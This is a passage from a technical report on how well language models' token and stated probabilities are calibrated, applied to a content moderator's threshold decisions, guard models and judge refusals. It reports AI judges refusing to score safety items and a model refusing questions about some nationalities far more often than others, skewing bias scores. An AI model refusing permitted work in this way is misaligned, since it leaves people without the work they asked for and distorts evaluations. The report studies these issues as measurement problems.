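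Temperature also affects that count, and Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5. If a model gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.90 and its only rival 0.10, 15 replies sampled at temperature 1 all give the leading answer 21% of the time. At 0.5, the leading answer's probability rises to 0.988, and all 15 replies give it 83% of the time. Sampling at a higher temperature would probably make some of the self-consistent errors they found inconsistent, but not those the model gives almost every time at temperature 1.

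A second model can catch some of the remaining errors. On questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on a second model's internal activations as it read the first model's answer. Adding it to a similar classifier on the first model raised the AUROC for detecting Llama3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87. The moderator could simply give her unanimous cases to a model from another developer, although two models trained on similar text may share more errors about moderation than about trivia.

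The model's stated confidence can also add information. Del and colleagues compared it with agreement for three reasoning models on 17 tasks. When they drew several replies, they averaged the stated confidence of those that gave the majority answer. The combined score is the average of agreement and stated confidence. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

| Tasks | Agreement, 2 replies | Agreement, 8 replies | Stated confidence, 8 replies | Combined, 2 replies | Combined, 8 replies |
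|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and other | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Two replies with both signals ranked answers better than eight replies with either alone. This is probably partly because two replies can only agree or disagree, which leaves many questions tied, and stated confidence separates them. The averages don't show exceptions such as law questions, where agreement among eight replies reached 0.668 and stated confidence only 0.594. Del and colleagues measured ranking, not calibration. The moderator could therefore use the combined score to decide which messages a person should check first, but she would have to fit it to labelled messages before comparing it with her threshold of 0.5.

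## Is a stated probability better than a token probability?

When the moderator asked the model directly for the probability that the message was harmful, it answered 70%, her highest estimate. Its renormalized first-token probability was 25%. The stated probability isn't necessarily better. Without special training, models tend to state a few high, round values whatever the question, and whether those values are better than token probabilities depends heavily on the prompt used to measure the token probabilities. Training can make stated probabilities very well calibrated on the tasks it uses, but much less well calibrated on others.

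### Where the leak goes when the model states a number

An evaluator can ask for a verbalized estimate in several forms:

- One number for the answer the model chooses, such as "Yes, 70%". With two options, No gets the other 30%. With four, the reply leaves open how the other three share it.
- A number for each option, such as 70% for Yes and 45% for No. Nothing makes these sum to 100%.
- A full distribution over the options, with an instruction that it must sum to 1.

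In all of these, the leaked mass is no longer visible. That is partly an improvement, because a reply can open with "This" and still end in a number, but refusals, confusion and doubt remain.

Some replies contain no usable probability. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) had to drop about a tenth of one model's replies on TruthfulQA, where long answers often hit the length limit before the model stated its probability. Refusals also lack a probability. If the questions dropped for these reasons are harder than the rest, the remaining stated probabilities will look more reliable than they should.

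When a model states a probability for each option separately, the probabilities may not add up to 1. If it gives 70% for Yes and 45% for No, dividing by the total gives 0.61 for Yes, but this again assumes that the error is proportional. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) collected several answers to the same question, averaged the stated confidence in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Even for a model they had trained to state calibrated confidence, the totals stayed near 1 only on the kind of question used in training. On other datasets they exceeded 1, so the model was placing too much combined confidence in contradictory answers.

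Telling a model to make its probabilities sum to 1 hides this warning sign, and models don't always comply. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) renormalized distributions with the wrong total and discarded invalid ones. This is sensible, but evaluators who do it should report how often they had to.

When the list of options is long, a zero in a model's stated distribution may mean only that the model left the option out. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 airports. For one departure airport, Llama-3.3-70B gave a nonzero probability to 19 airports in a single reply, and to 32 across 20 replies.

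A stated probability is also a single draw from the model's distribution over numerals. Suppose the moderator's model gives "70" a probability of 0.5, "80" 0.3 and "30" 0.2. The average is 65%, but one reply in five would state 30%, and the message would stay up.

An evaluator who can read the token probabilities can take that average directly. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) did so in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* for Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. The AUROC rose from 0.644 to 0.765, so the written number had omitted information about which answers were right. The ECE barely improved, from 0.472 to 0.442, because the whole distribution over numerals was too high.

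Asking for several estimates is an alternative that needs no token access. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked 15 model configurations, including gpt-6.1-sol and claude-sonnet-5.5, to judge how likely a statement was before and after receiving new information. Asking for five candidate probabilities with weights, then taking their weighted average, reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale in all 15, by 7 to 39 percentage points. In most configurations, the estimates also moved less in response to the new information. The dataset records only whether a probability should rise or fall, so the experiment can't show which estimates were better calibrated.

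### The dispute of 2023

*Just Ask for Calibration* made the original case for stated probabilities by testing five RLHF models on trivia, school science and common misconceptions. It compared the probability each model stated for its best guess with the share of ten sampled replies that gave the most common answer. The table shows the ECE for two of the models.

| Model and questions | Agreement among ten replies | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
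|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1, TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Claude 1, SciQ | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 1, TruthfulQA | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |

For the last column, the evaluator prompted the model for four possible answers with a probability for each, and kept the most probable one. The idea comes from a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Asking for several answers made a large difference on SciQ and TruthfulQA. Step-by-step reasoning before the answer did not improve the stated probabilities.

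The paper's baseline, which it calls the model's conditional probability, is a sampling frequency, because most of the models' interfaces did not provide token probabilities. The results are therefore not direct evidence about token probabilities. For the Claude models, the sampling software also drew only from the most likely tokens that together held 70% of the probability. This makes replies more alike and probably made the baseline look more overconfident than it would have with unrestricted sampling.

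A month later, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gave evidence against stated probabilities. It tested five models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on eight datasets that included arithmetic, law and ethics. Most stated values fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. GPT-4 did best, with an average ECE of 0.18, but its average AUROC was only 0.627.

When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on grade-school maths problems, it stated 100% confidence in every answer and was right 93.6% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was therefore only 0.064, even though its stated confidence was no help in telling wrong answers from right ones.

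For GPT-3.5, agreement among five sampled replies ranked answers better than a single stated confidence, with an average AUROC of 0.730 against 0.564. A single reply that listed several guesses with probabilities had an AUROC of 0.652, and its ECE was slightly lower than that of agreement (0.178 against 0.187).

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions. Both found that having the model list several guesses helps. *Just Ask for Calibration* focused mostly on calibration in factual recall, where asking the model for a probability did well, while Xiong and colleagues put more weight on ranking and included harder reasoning tasks. Even in *Just Ask for Calibration*, agreement among ten replies ranked Claude 1's answers better than its stated probabilities did on all three datasets.

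These models are long out of date, and so are the figures. But in their 2026 benchmark, Müller and colleagues still found that stated probabilities mostly bunched at a few high values.

### Same answers, different winner

Kim and Kang tested how much the comparison between stated and token probabilities depends on how an evaluator reads the token probability. They used five instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters and four question sets (TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and part of MMLU), which gave 20 settings of 734 to 1,155 questions each. The models mostly wrote free-text answers, even to questions that come with options.

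Each model gave a best guess and a probability in one reply, using the prompt from *Just Ask for Calibration*. Kim and Kang then froze the guess, its stated probability and the judgment of whether it was right. The only thing they changed was the text in front of the guess when they computed its token score, which was the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. They used three contexts:

- The bare question followed by "Answer:", with the guess opening the model's reply.
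- The same question, but with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply.
- The full prompt that had produced the guess, including the request for a probability.

| Score | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token score, bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score, "Answer:" in the reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token score, original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

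The stated probability has a higher AUROC than the token score after a bare question, but a lower one under the original prompt. The average ECE hardly changes between the two prompts, but only because large changes in individual settings cancel out. Switching from the bare question to the original prompt changed the ECE gap between the two methods by 0.287 on average. With the bare question, the gap averaged 0.304, so the prompt, which many papers barely describe, mattered about as much as the difference between methods that they set out to measure. Counting only reversals that were clear of sampling noise, the better method changed in 8 of the 20 settings by ECE and also in 8 by AUROC.

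The prompt changed the token score's level as well as its order. The score averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 under the original prompt. It was below the model's accuracy in 18 settings after the bare question and above it in all 20 under the original prompt.

Leakage is the likely reason. A chat model given a bare question may well answer in a sentence, so "Paris" gets little probability as the start of a reply. Free-text answers have no option set to renormalize over, so the lost probability directly affects the score.

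The follow-up tests fit this explanation. Moving "Answer:" into the reply changed little. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, moved the average AUROC gap from 0.153 in favour of the stated probability to 0.019 in favour of the token score. The confidence request then added a further 0.036. When the prompt instead included lettered options and an instruction to reply with a letter, the method with the higher AUROC never changed. The ECE gap shifted by at most 0.057 for four of the models, but by 0.148 and 0.343 for Qwen3.5-9B.

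A comparison between stated and token confidence therefore applies only to the pair of prompts it used. For example, Xiong and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.605 for methods with access to the model's internals and 0.522 for methods without it. That 0.083 difference is less than half the average shift of 0.189 that Kim and Kang produced by changing the context. It may be real, but another prompt could easily have given a different result.

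The experiment also gives reasons to doubt stated probabilities. Kim and Kang placed answers of their own choosing after "Guess:" and had the model write only the probability. On average, the reference answer got just 0.056 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. The two answers got the same probability in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got a higher one in 22%. Confidence also depended on how the answer was written. On TriviaQA, the dataset's main form of a correct answer got 0.114 more than the first listed alias, which was just as correct.

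The shift also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters and was weaker in base models. Nobody has run the same test on closed models or on models that reason before they answer, but the resulting advice is easy to follow. If a model will judge its own answer, the evaluator should read the token probability under the prompt that produced the answer, and refit any threshold or calibration layer when that prompt changes. The moderator's Yes/No question resembles the lettered format more than the free-text one, so her verdict is probably less fragile. She can check by scoring both the stated and the token probabilities on her labelled messages.

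### Training models to state calibrated probabilities

Reasoning training usually rewards a correct answer and ignores the confidence attached to it, so "Yes, 100%" and "Yes, 60%" earn the same. Damani and colleagues changed the reward. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model write an answer and a confidence $q$, then subtracts the Brier score:

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

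Here $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The model's expected score is highest when its stated probability $q$ equals its probability of being right $p$, and that score is $p^2$. With a 70% chance of being right, a model that states 0.7 scores 0.49 on average, while one that states 1 scores 0.40. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

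The Brier score matters here because its penalty is bounded. With log loss, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and is given with 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. The model would then learn to give wrong answers to hard questions.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model couldn't always know the answer. After training on correctness alone, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level. RLCR lowered the ECE to 0.03 and raised the AUROC to 0.69, while accuracy fell by about one point. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered the ECE only to 0.34, so most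 of the improvement came from the reward.

The same experiment also measured the average probability of the answer's tokens in the correctness-trained model. This average was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36, but its AUROC of 0.72 was slightly better than that of RLCR's stated confidence. So even a well-trained stated probability may not rank answers better than token probabilities on the training task. On six other datasets, however, RLCR's stated confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.68 compared with 0.60.

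### Why the stated values still bunch

A model trained this way can learn only from the numbers it actually writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled replies from three reasoning models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the stated values were below 0.5, and wrong answers got high values too. Let $\pi_i$ be how often the model writes value $i$, $u_i$ the average reward for writing it, and $J$ the average reward over all values. The push that training gives to the logit $\eta_i$ of that value is

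$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose the model is right 30% of the time on some hard questions but writes 0.95 in 99% of replies and 0.30 in the other 1%. Training pushes it towards 0.30 with a strength of about 0.004, because it rarely writes 0.30 and so is rarely rewarded for it. If it wrote the two values equally often, the push would be 0.106, about 25 times as strong.

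Qwen3-8B behaved much like this under RLCR. Its ECE fell during training, but its AUROC did not rise. From an easier to a harder set of maths problems, its accuracy dropped by 39.1%, but its average stated confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

As a remedy, Wang, Luo and colleagues propose CalibSFT, a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. It samples 50 replies to each question and gives each reply a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the reply's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, right replies get (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8 and wrong ones get (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.3, so the average target is still 0.6. The training set includes equal numbers of replies for each target value, so the model gets used to writing low numbers as well as high ones. The model learns confidence from all these replies but reasoning only from the correct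 ones.

Starting with CalibSFT lowered RLCR's ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight general question sets. It also improved calibration for the four other reinforcement learning methods the study tried. But CalibSFT without later reinforcement learning lowered AUROC on the general questions from 0.66 to 0.61.

Fan and colleagues avoid writing the number altogether. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and reads their relative probability at a fixed place after the answer:

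$$c = \frac{p_H}{p_H + p_L} = \sigma(z_H - z_L)$$

The symbols $z_H$ and $z_L$ are the two logits. This is also renormalization, but the tokens H and L have no synonyms or everyday uses, and training pushes the ratio towards the observed rate of correct answers. Because $c$ is a smooth ("differentiable") function of the model's weights, the training software can compute exactly how to change it, instead of waiting for the model to write a better number by chance.

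The readout also gives finer control over thresholds. On maths problems, an evaluator could choose among 372 thresholds with CREDO but only 15 with RLCR. On coding problems, DCPO, another method that trains stated confidence, gave its highest value to half of all answers. A moderator with scores like that couldn't set aside the most certain tenth of cases for automatic removal. More distinct values are useful only if the higher ones go to answers that are more likely to be correct. Fan and colleagues found that CREDO also had a higher AUROC than the baselines on the kind of task it was trained on.

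### Does the calibration survive a change of task?

The timing of the stated confidence also matters. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) had models state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. They trained the earlier number towards the share of sampled replies that were right, and the later one towards whether the particular reply was right. Swapping these targets raised the later number's expected calibration error on all three outside datasets at both model sizes. For a 30-billion-parameter model on graduate-level science questions, it rose from 0.025 to 0.143.

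A confidence stated before the answer is no use to the moderator by itself, because "I have an 80% chance of judging this correctly" doesn't show whether the model leans towards Yes or No.

The table compares ECE on the kind of task used in training with ECE on other tasks. The studies used different models and questions, so the useful comparison is within each row.

| Study | Training | Familiar tasks | Other tasks |
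|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Damani and colleagues | RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | RLCR | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Fan and colleagues | CREDO | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Finlay and colleagues | CALIBER, 7B model | 0.03 | 0.08 to 0.30 |

Both CREDO figures are for maths problems, one after training on maths (a single run) and the other after training on code. Software can check answers in both code and maths, so going from code to maths is a milder change than going from maths to trivia.

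Calibration got worse outside the training domain every time, though confidence training still beat correctness-only training wherever a study compared them. CALIBER's worst ECE, 0.30, comes from SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, of which the 7B model got 5% right. If the model was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence averaged about 35%.

With an average gap of 0.2, a stated probability of 0.6 could correspond to a true probability of 0.4, which is on the other side of the moderator's threshold. None of the models in these studies was trained or tested on moderation, so she would need to check such a model on her own messages as carefully as any other.

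### Predicting what people will answer

Stated distributions have a better record at a different task, predicting how a group of people will respond. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on a biased coin and found their token probabilities badly miscalibrated. The models came much closer to the coin's bias when they stated the distribution or wrote out a sequence of 30 flips. A model can describe a distribution correctly without producing samples that follow it, which the paper calls a "knowledge-to-simulation gap."

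Kambhatla and colleagues compared stated distributions with sampled answers on surveys about health, public opinion and values. They scored each by its similarity to the real responses, where 100 means identical. When prompts didn't mention any demographic group, stated distributions averaged 80.1 and sampled answers 64.0 across the strongest model in each of five families.

But Kambhatla and colleagues handicapped the sampling method by drawing only five replies at a temperature of 0.7. Five replies can produce only multiples of 20%, and the low temperature exaggerates the most common answer. When they fitted a correction on real survey responses, the scores were nearly equal, at 85.1 for stated distributions and 84.6 for sampling. One to ten survey distributions were enough to fit a useful correction. Much of the apparent advantage of stated distributions therefore came from distortion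 that a correction could remove.

A distribution built from individual answers can also be too narrow. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had models predict people's behaviour in economic games and their answers to personality tests. General-purpose models predicted the population's average more accurately than models trained on behavioural data, but tended to underestimate how much people differ. The behavioural models preserved more of that variety.

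A stable stated distribution can still be wrong. In the airport study, each model soon settled on a consistent set of favourites when Huang, Diggans and colleagues repeated the question. But Llama models of different sizes had the same five favourites less than 13% of the time, so at most one could have been right about the travellers.

These results don't show that stated credences about facts are better. A question like "What share of people trust vaccines?" has a numerical answer that may appear in the model's training data, and the model can draw on that figure when it states a distribution. Its token probabilities over the survey options instead reflect which option it would pick, and RLHF often concentrates them on one answer. No published figure gives the model's credence in a single fact, so stating that credence well requires estimating how often the model is wrong on similar questions.

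Suppose the moderator's message does break the policy, but only 60% of raters would call it harmful. A benchmark of survey predictions would score a stated probability of 0.60 as perfect and one of 0.95 as off by 35 points. But 0.95 is better for her decision, because as a credence that the message breaks the policy it has a Brier score of 0.0025, compared with 0.16 for 0.60 (lower is better).

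## Which credences are fit for safety-relevant decisions?

The moderator doesn't need an exact credence. She needs to know which side of a threshold it falls on, and the threshold depends on what her mistakes cost. Let $c$ be the credence that a message is harmful, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of removing a harmless message, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of leaving a harmful one up. Removing the message costs $(1-c)\,C_{\text{false}}$ on average, and leaving it up costs $c\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Removal is cheaper when

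$$c > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

Depending on how the leaked 0.60 splits, the credence for her message lies between 0.10 and 0.70. The table shows what she would do with it at different costs.

| Cost of a miss (false alarm = 1) | Threshold | Renormalized, 0.25 | Replies followed to the end, 0.60 | Interval, 0.10–0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | Remove | Remove | Remove |
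| 2 | 0.33 | Leave up | Remove | Ask a person |
| 1 | 0.50 | Leave up | Remove | Ask a person |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | Leave up | Leave up | Leave up |

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, even the raw 0.10 is above the threshold, so she doesn't need to find out where the leaked mass went. For this message, the leak matters only when a miss is between 0.43 and 9 times as bad as a false alarm.

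If either mistake has a loss of 1 and asking a person to review the case has a loss of 0.2, review has the lowest expected loss whenever the credence is between 0.2 and 0.8. Both 0.25 and 0.60 are in that range, so the case should go to review under either method, even though the two methods lead to different decisions about removal when review isn't an option.

All this assumes that the credences are calibrated for her platform. Suppose 0.60 is calibrated for a sample in which half the messages are harmful. Corrected for a platform where 5% are harmful, it becomes 0.07, so the message stays up even at the 0.09 threshold.

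### Calibration, ranking and the direction of errors

The broadest test of these credences in moderation is Safety-Flag, the source of the fitted temperatures of 2.7 to 9. Hu built it from seven existing safety benchmarks, which cover harmful requests, jailbreak attempts, immoral actions, offensive dialogue, implied hatred of groups, and harmless prompts that look dangerous. Each contributes about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful. A model chooses (A) to flag an item or (B) not to, and states its confidence from 1 to 10.

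Hu renormalized the token probabilities over the two letters, so the scores don't show how much probability leaked to other tokens. Leakage probably mattered little here, since all but 2 of 8,388 outputs contained a readable verdict.

The table gives results for the six general-purpose models. The last column gives two error rates, first for all items and then for the half where the model's token confidence was highest.

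| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | Token ECE | Token ECE after one temperature | Stated ECE | Error rate, all → top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 0.126 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 13.6% → 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 0.037 | 0.105 | 17.3% → 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 0.051 | 0.086 | 20.5% → 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 0.035 | 0.166 | 25.5% → 12.0% |
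| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 32.2% → 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.118 | 0.189 | 46.4% → 33.2% |

OLMo has almost the lowest token ECE but misses more than half of the harmful items. Its overall ECE averages over benign items, where it is 0.063, and harmful items, where it is 0.310. Llama shows the opposite pattern, with 0.730 on benign items and 0.030 on harmful ones. A moderator who chose a model by overall ECE could therefore pick one that is badly calibrated on the messages she most wants to catch.

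Stated confidence had a lower ECE than uncorrected token confidence for every model. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models (2026)* reports the same result for most of its comparisons outside moderation. But fitting a single temperature cut the token ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, to below the stated ECE for every model except OLMo. Hu measured the corrected figures on random halves of the data, so small differences mean little.

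Token confidence also did best at picking out likely errors. Hu measured this with AURC, the average error rate as a moderator automates more items, starting with the most confident. Token confidence had the lowest (best) AURC for all six models. For Gemma, its AURC was 0.082, against 0.097 for stated confidence and 0.163 for agreement among sampled answers. However, Hu drew only five answers per item, which put the sampling method at a disadvantage because it left many items tied.

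For a short verdict without reasoning, the best-supported choice is a token probability with a fitted temperature. This method requires labelled examples and access to log-probabilities. One of Hu's reference models, gpt-5.4-mini, does not provide log-probabilities, so only its verdict and stated confidence are available.

Some of the models' errors depended more on which letter stood for "flag" than on the content. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", the main error switched between missing harmful items and flagging benign ones in 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On moral judgments, the share of harmful items OLMo missed fell from 80% to 2%, while the share of benign items it flagged rose from 3% to 73%. Rewording the instruction switched the main error in only 1 of the 12 combinations. The moderator can cancel a constant preference for one letter by asking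 about each message under both letter assignments and averaging the log-odds of "flag".

### Putting costs on the errors

To compare moderators, Hu uses an average cost per item, with the cost of a false alarm set to 1:

$$R = (1-\pi)\,\text{FA} + \pi\lambda\,\text{Miss}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of harmful content, FA and Miss are the two error rates, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for a miss. The table applies the formula with 5% harmful content and adds the option of not moderating.

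| Policy | Miss costs 1 | Miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everything up | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Hu recommends OLMo when harmful content is rare. If false alarms and misses are weighted equally, OLMo does beat Qwen, but leaving everything up beats both. None of the 13 systems in the benchmark would do better than leaving everything up under those conditions, because even a 4% false-alarm rate produces many errors when 95% of messages are harmless.

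The systems do this badly because they reach verdicts using a fixed threshold that ignores both prevalence and how bad each kind of error is. Hu points out that neither temperature scaling nor human review changes a model's false alarms and misses. Moving the threshold does change them, and calibrated credences can be used to decide where to set it.

A low threshold requires precise log-probabilities. The 0.09 threshold corresponds to odds of about 1 to 10 after temperature scaling. The odds before scaling are about 1 to 500 for a temperature of 2.7 and 1 to a billion for a temperature of 9. If the software rounds small probabilities to zero, or returns only the top 20 tokens, the moderator can't tell which side of the threshold a message with odds this small is on.

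### Are dedicated guard models better?

A guard model is a language model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. Hu ran four of them on six of the seven benchmarks, leaving out moral judgments, which guard models aren't built for.

| System | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
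| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

The guards raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated than the general-purpose average. But ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed half of the harmful items. WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks named after them, which inflates their results. On benchmarks without known overlap, the guards' average ECE was 0.13.

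Guard models were already overconfident in 2024, when *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* tested nine of them on 12 datasets. The lowest average ECE was 0.144 for judging users' prompts and 0.114 for judging models' responses. Calibration also depended on which model had written the response. Llama-Guard's ECE was 0.105 on responses by Llama2 and 0.494 on responses by Solar, another chat model. WildGuard classified jailbreak prompts well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its confidence was badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.349.

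The same study found that contextual calibration worked well for users' prompts, despite its doubtful assumption about empty inputs, but that temperature scaling worked better for responses.

Among newer guards, higher accuracy still doesn't guarantee better calibration. *Safety Reconstructed (2026)* counts how often a guard is wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, among the strongest classifiers in the comparison, made substantially more of these errors than LLaDA-Guard, which is built on a diffusion model and had the lowest average ECE, at 0.0875. Confident errors matter more to the moderator than average calibration does, because no one reviews them.

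Reasoning can make a guard's scores useless for setting thresholds. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient? (2026)*, a guard that wrote only a label had an ECE of 0.043, which fitting a single temperature reduced to 0.015. A guard that reasoned first gave 99.8% of items a score of 0 or 1. When only 1% of benign items could be flagged, it kept about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items it catches. If more than 1% of benign items and most harmful items score exactly 1, no threshold can separate the two groups. Averaging scores over several chains of reasoning might restore some intermediate scores, but a real-time moderation service may not have time to generate the extra chains.

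### Refusals are the dangerous leak

Unlike a stray line break, a refusal is often evidence about the message. Suppose a judge model reads 100 messages, of which 20 are harmful. It refuses to assess 10 of the harmful messages and 4 of the harmless ones, and gets every other verdict right. An evaluator who drops the refusals finds 10 harmful messages among 86, or about 12%, when the true share is 20%. The estimate is too low because the judge refused half of the harmful messages but only 5% of the harmless ones.

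The evaluator can bound the effect of the refusals by treating the 14 refused messages first as all harmless and then as all harmful, which gives a range of 10% to 24%. She can also treat a refusal as evidence of harm. In this example, 10 of the 14 refused messages are harmful, so a refusal corresponds to a credence of 0.71. If wrongly removing a message is as bad as wrongly keeping one, that would be enough to remove the message. The figure has to come from labelled messages, because another judge might refuse anything that mentions a sensitive topic, harmful or not.

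*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2 (2026)* used Claude as the judge when evaluating a Brazilian-Portuguese model. Claude refused to score two of the six safety questions, whatever the model answered. The software averaged the other four scores, and the original report didn't show that two were missing. The paper now recommends reporting the judge's refusals for each item.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) evaluation software, separates failures by the judge from failures by the model it judges. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a refusal by the tested model normally stays in the total and scores zero. If the judge's verdict is unreadable, Inspect leaves the item out of the average and counts it as unscored. That count can miss items where the judge refuses on only some runs. For example, if Inspect runs an item twice and the judge approves the first answer but gives no readable verdict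 on the second, Inspect by default gives the item full marks and does not count it as unscored. An evaluator who suspects that the judge is refusing should check the individual runs.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of how language model judges react to rewording, records refusals flagged by the provider separately from verdicts its software couldn't parse. A refusal needs a different remedy from a verdict written in the wrong format.

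Treating refusals as ordinary answers doesn't solve the problem either. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about people who differed in nationality and mental health. Only Llama 3.1 refused. On questions about social situations, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. On questions about what action to take, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans.

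Removing the refusals hid this difference. Scoring them was worse, because most judges that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones treated a polite refusal as unbiased. Without the refusals, one judge flagged answers about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans. With them, the ratio fell to 2.03, so the group that Llama refused more often appeared to be treated better. A judge that sees one answer at a time can't detect a difference in refusal rates between groups, so the evaluator has to count the refusals for each group.

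Refusals are easy to miscount. Kashif and colleagues' search for phrases such as "I can't" at first missed 20 refusals about North Koreans because Llama had used a curly apostrophe. This error lowered the ratio of refusal rates on the second set of questions from 1.76 to 1.15.

### A format that hides refusals

Leaked mass can reveal refusals only if the format allows the model to refuse. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compares how Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B responded to questions from WMDP with and without answer options. WMDP is a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

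Without answer options, Llama refused in about 10% of its replies and Qwen in about 1%. With options, both almost never refused, even on questions that Llama usually refused without them. Both models also answered those questions correctly about as often as questions they never refused. The multiple-choice score therefore measured what the models knew, but it was almost useless for predicting whether they would refuse to share it.

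When the option mass is high, with almost all the probability on the letters, the evaluator can't tell from the token probabilities whether the question is unproblematic or the format has suppressed a refusal that would have appeared in ordinary use. An evaluation of whether a model refuses dangerous requests therefore needs open-ended replies, as Epifantsev and colleagues recommend. The moderator, by contrast, wants a verdict on someone else's message, so a format that discourages refusals may suit her, provided the forced verdicts are accurate when checked against her labels.

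When the format permits refusals, the first token can help identify them. In the open-ended replies, "I" opened 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other replies. Given how often Llama refused, about 87% of its replies that began with "I" were refusals. Qwen refused much less, and only about 60% of its replies that began with "I" or "As" were refusals. A moderator could use the probability on such openers as a refusal warning that takes little compute, but she should read a sample of replies before relying on it.

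### Does a "none of these" option help?

Adding a "none of the above" option may not capture all the probability that fits no listed answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that even their largest model chose this option too rarely. Epifantsev and colleagues cite later work by Góral and colleagues in which every listed option was wrong. Models with alignment training tended to pick one anyway, while base models were more likely to decline.

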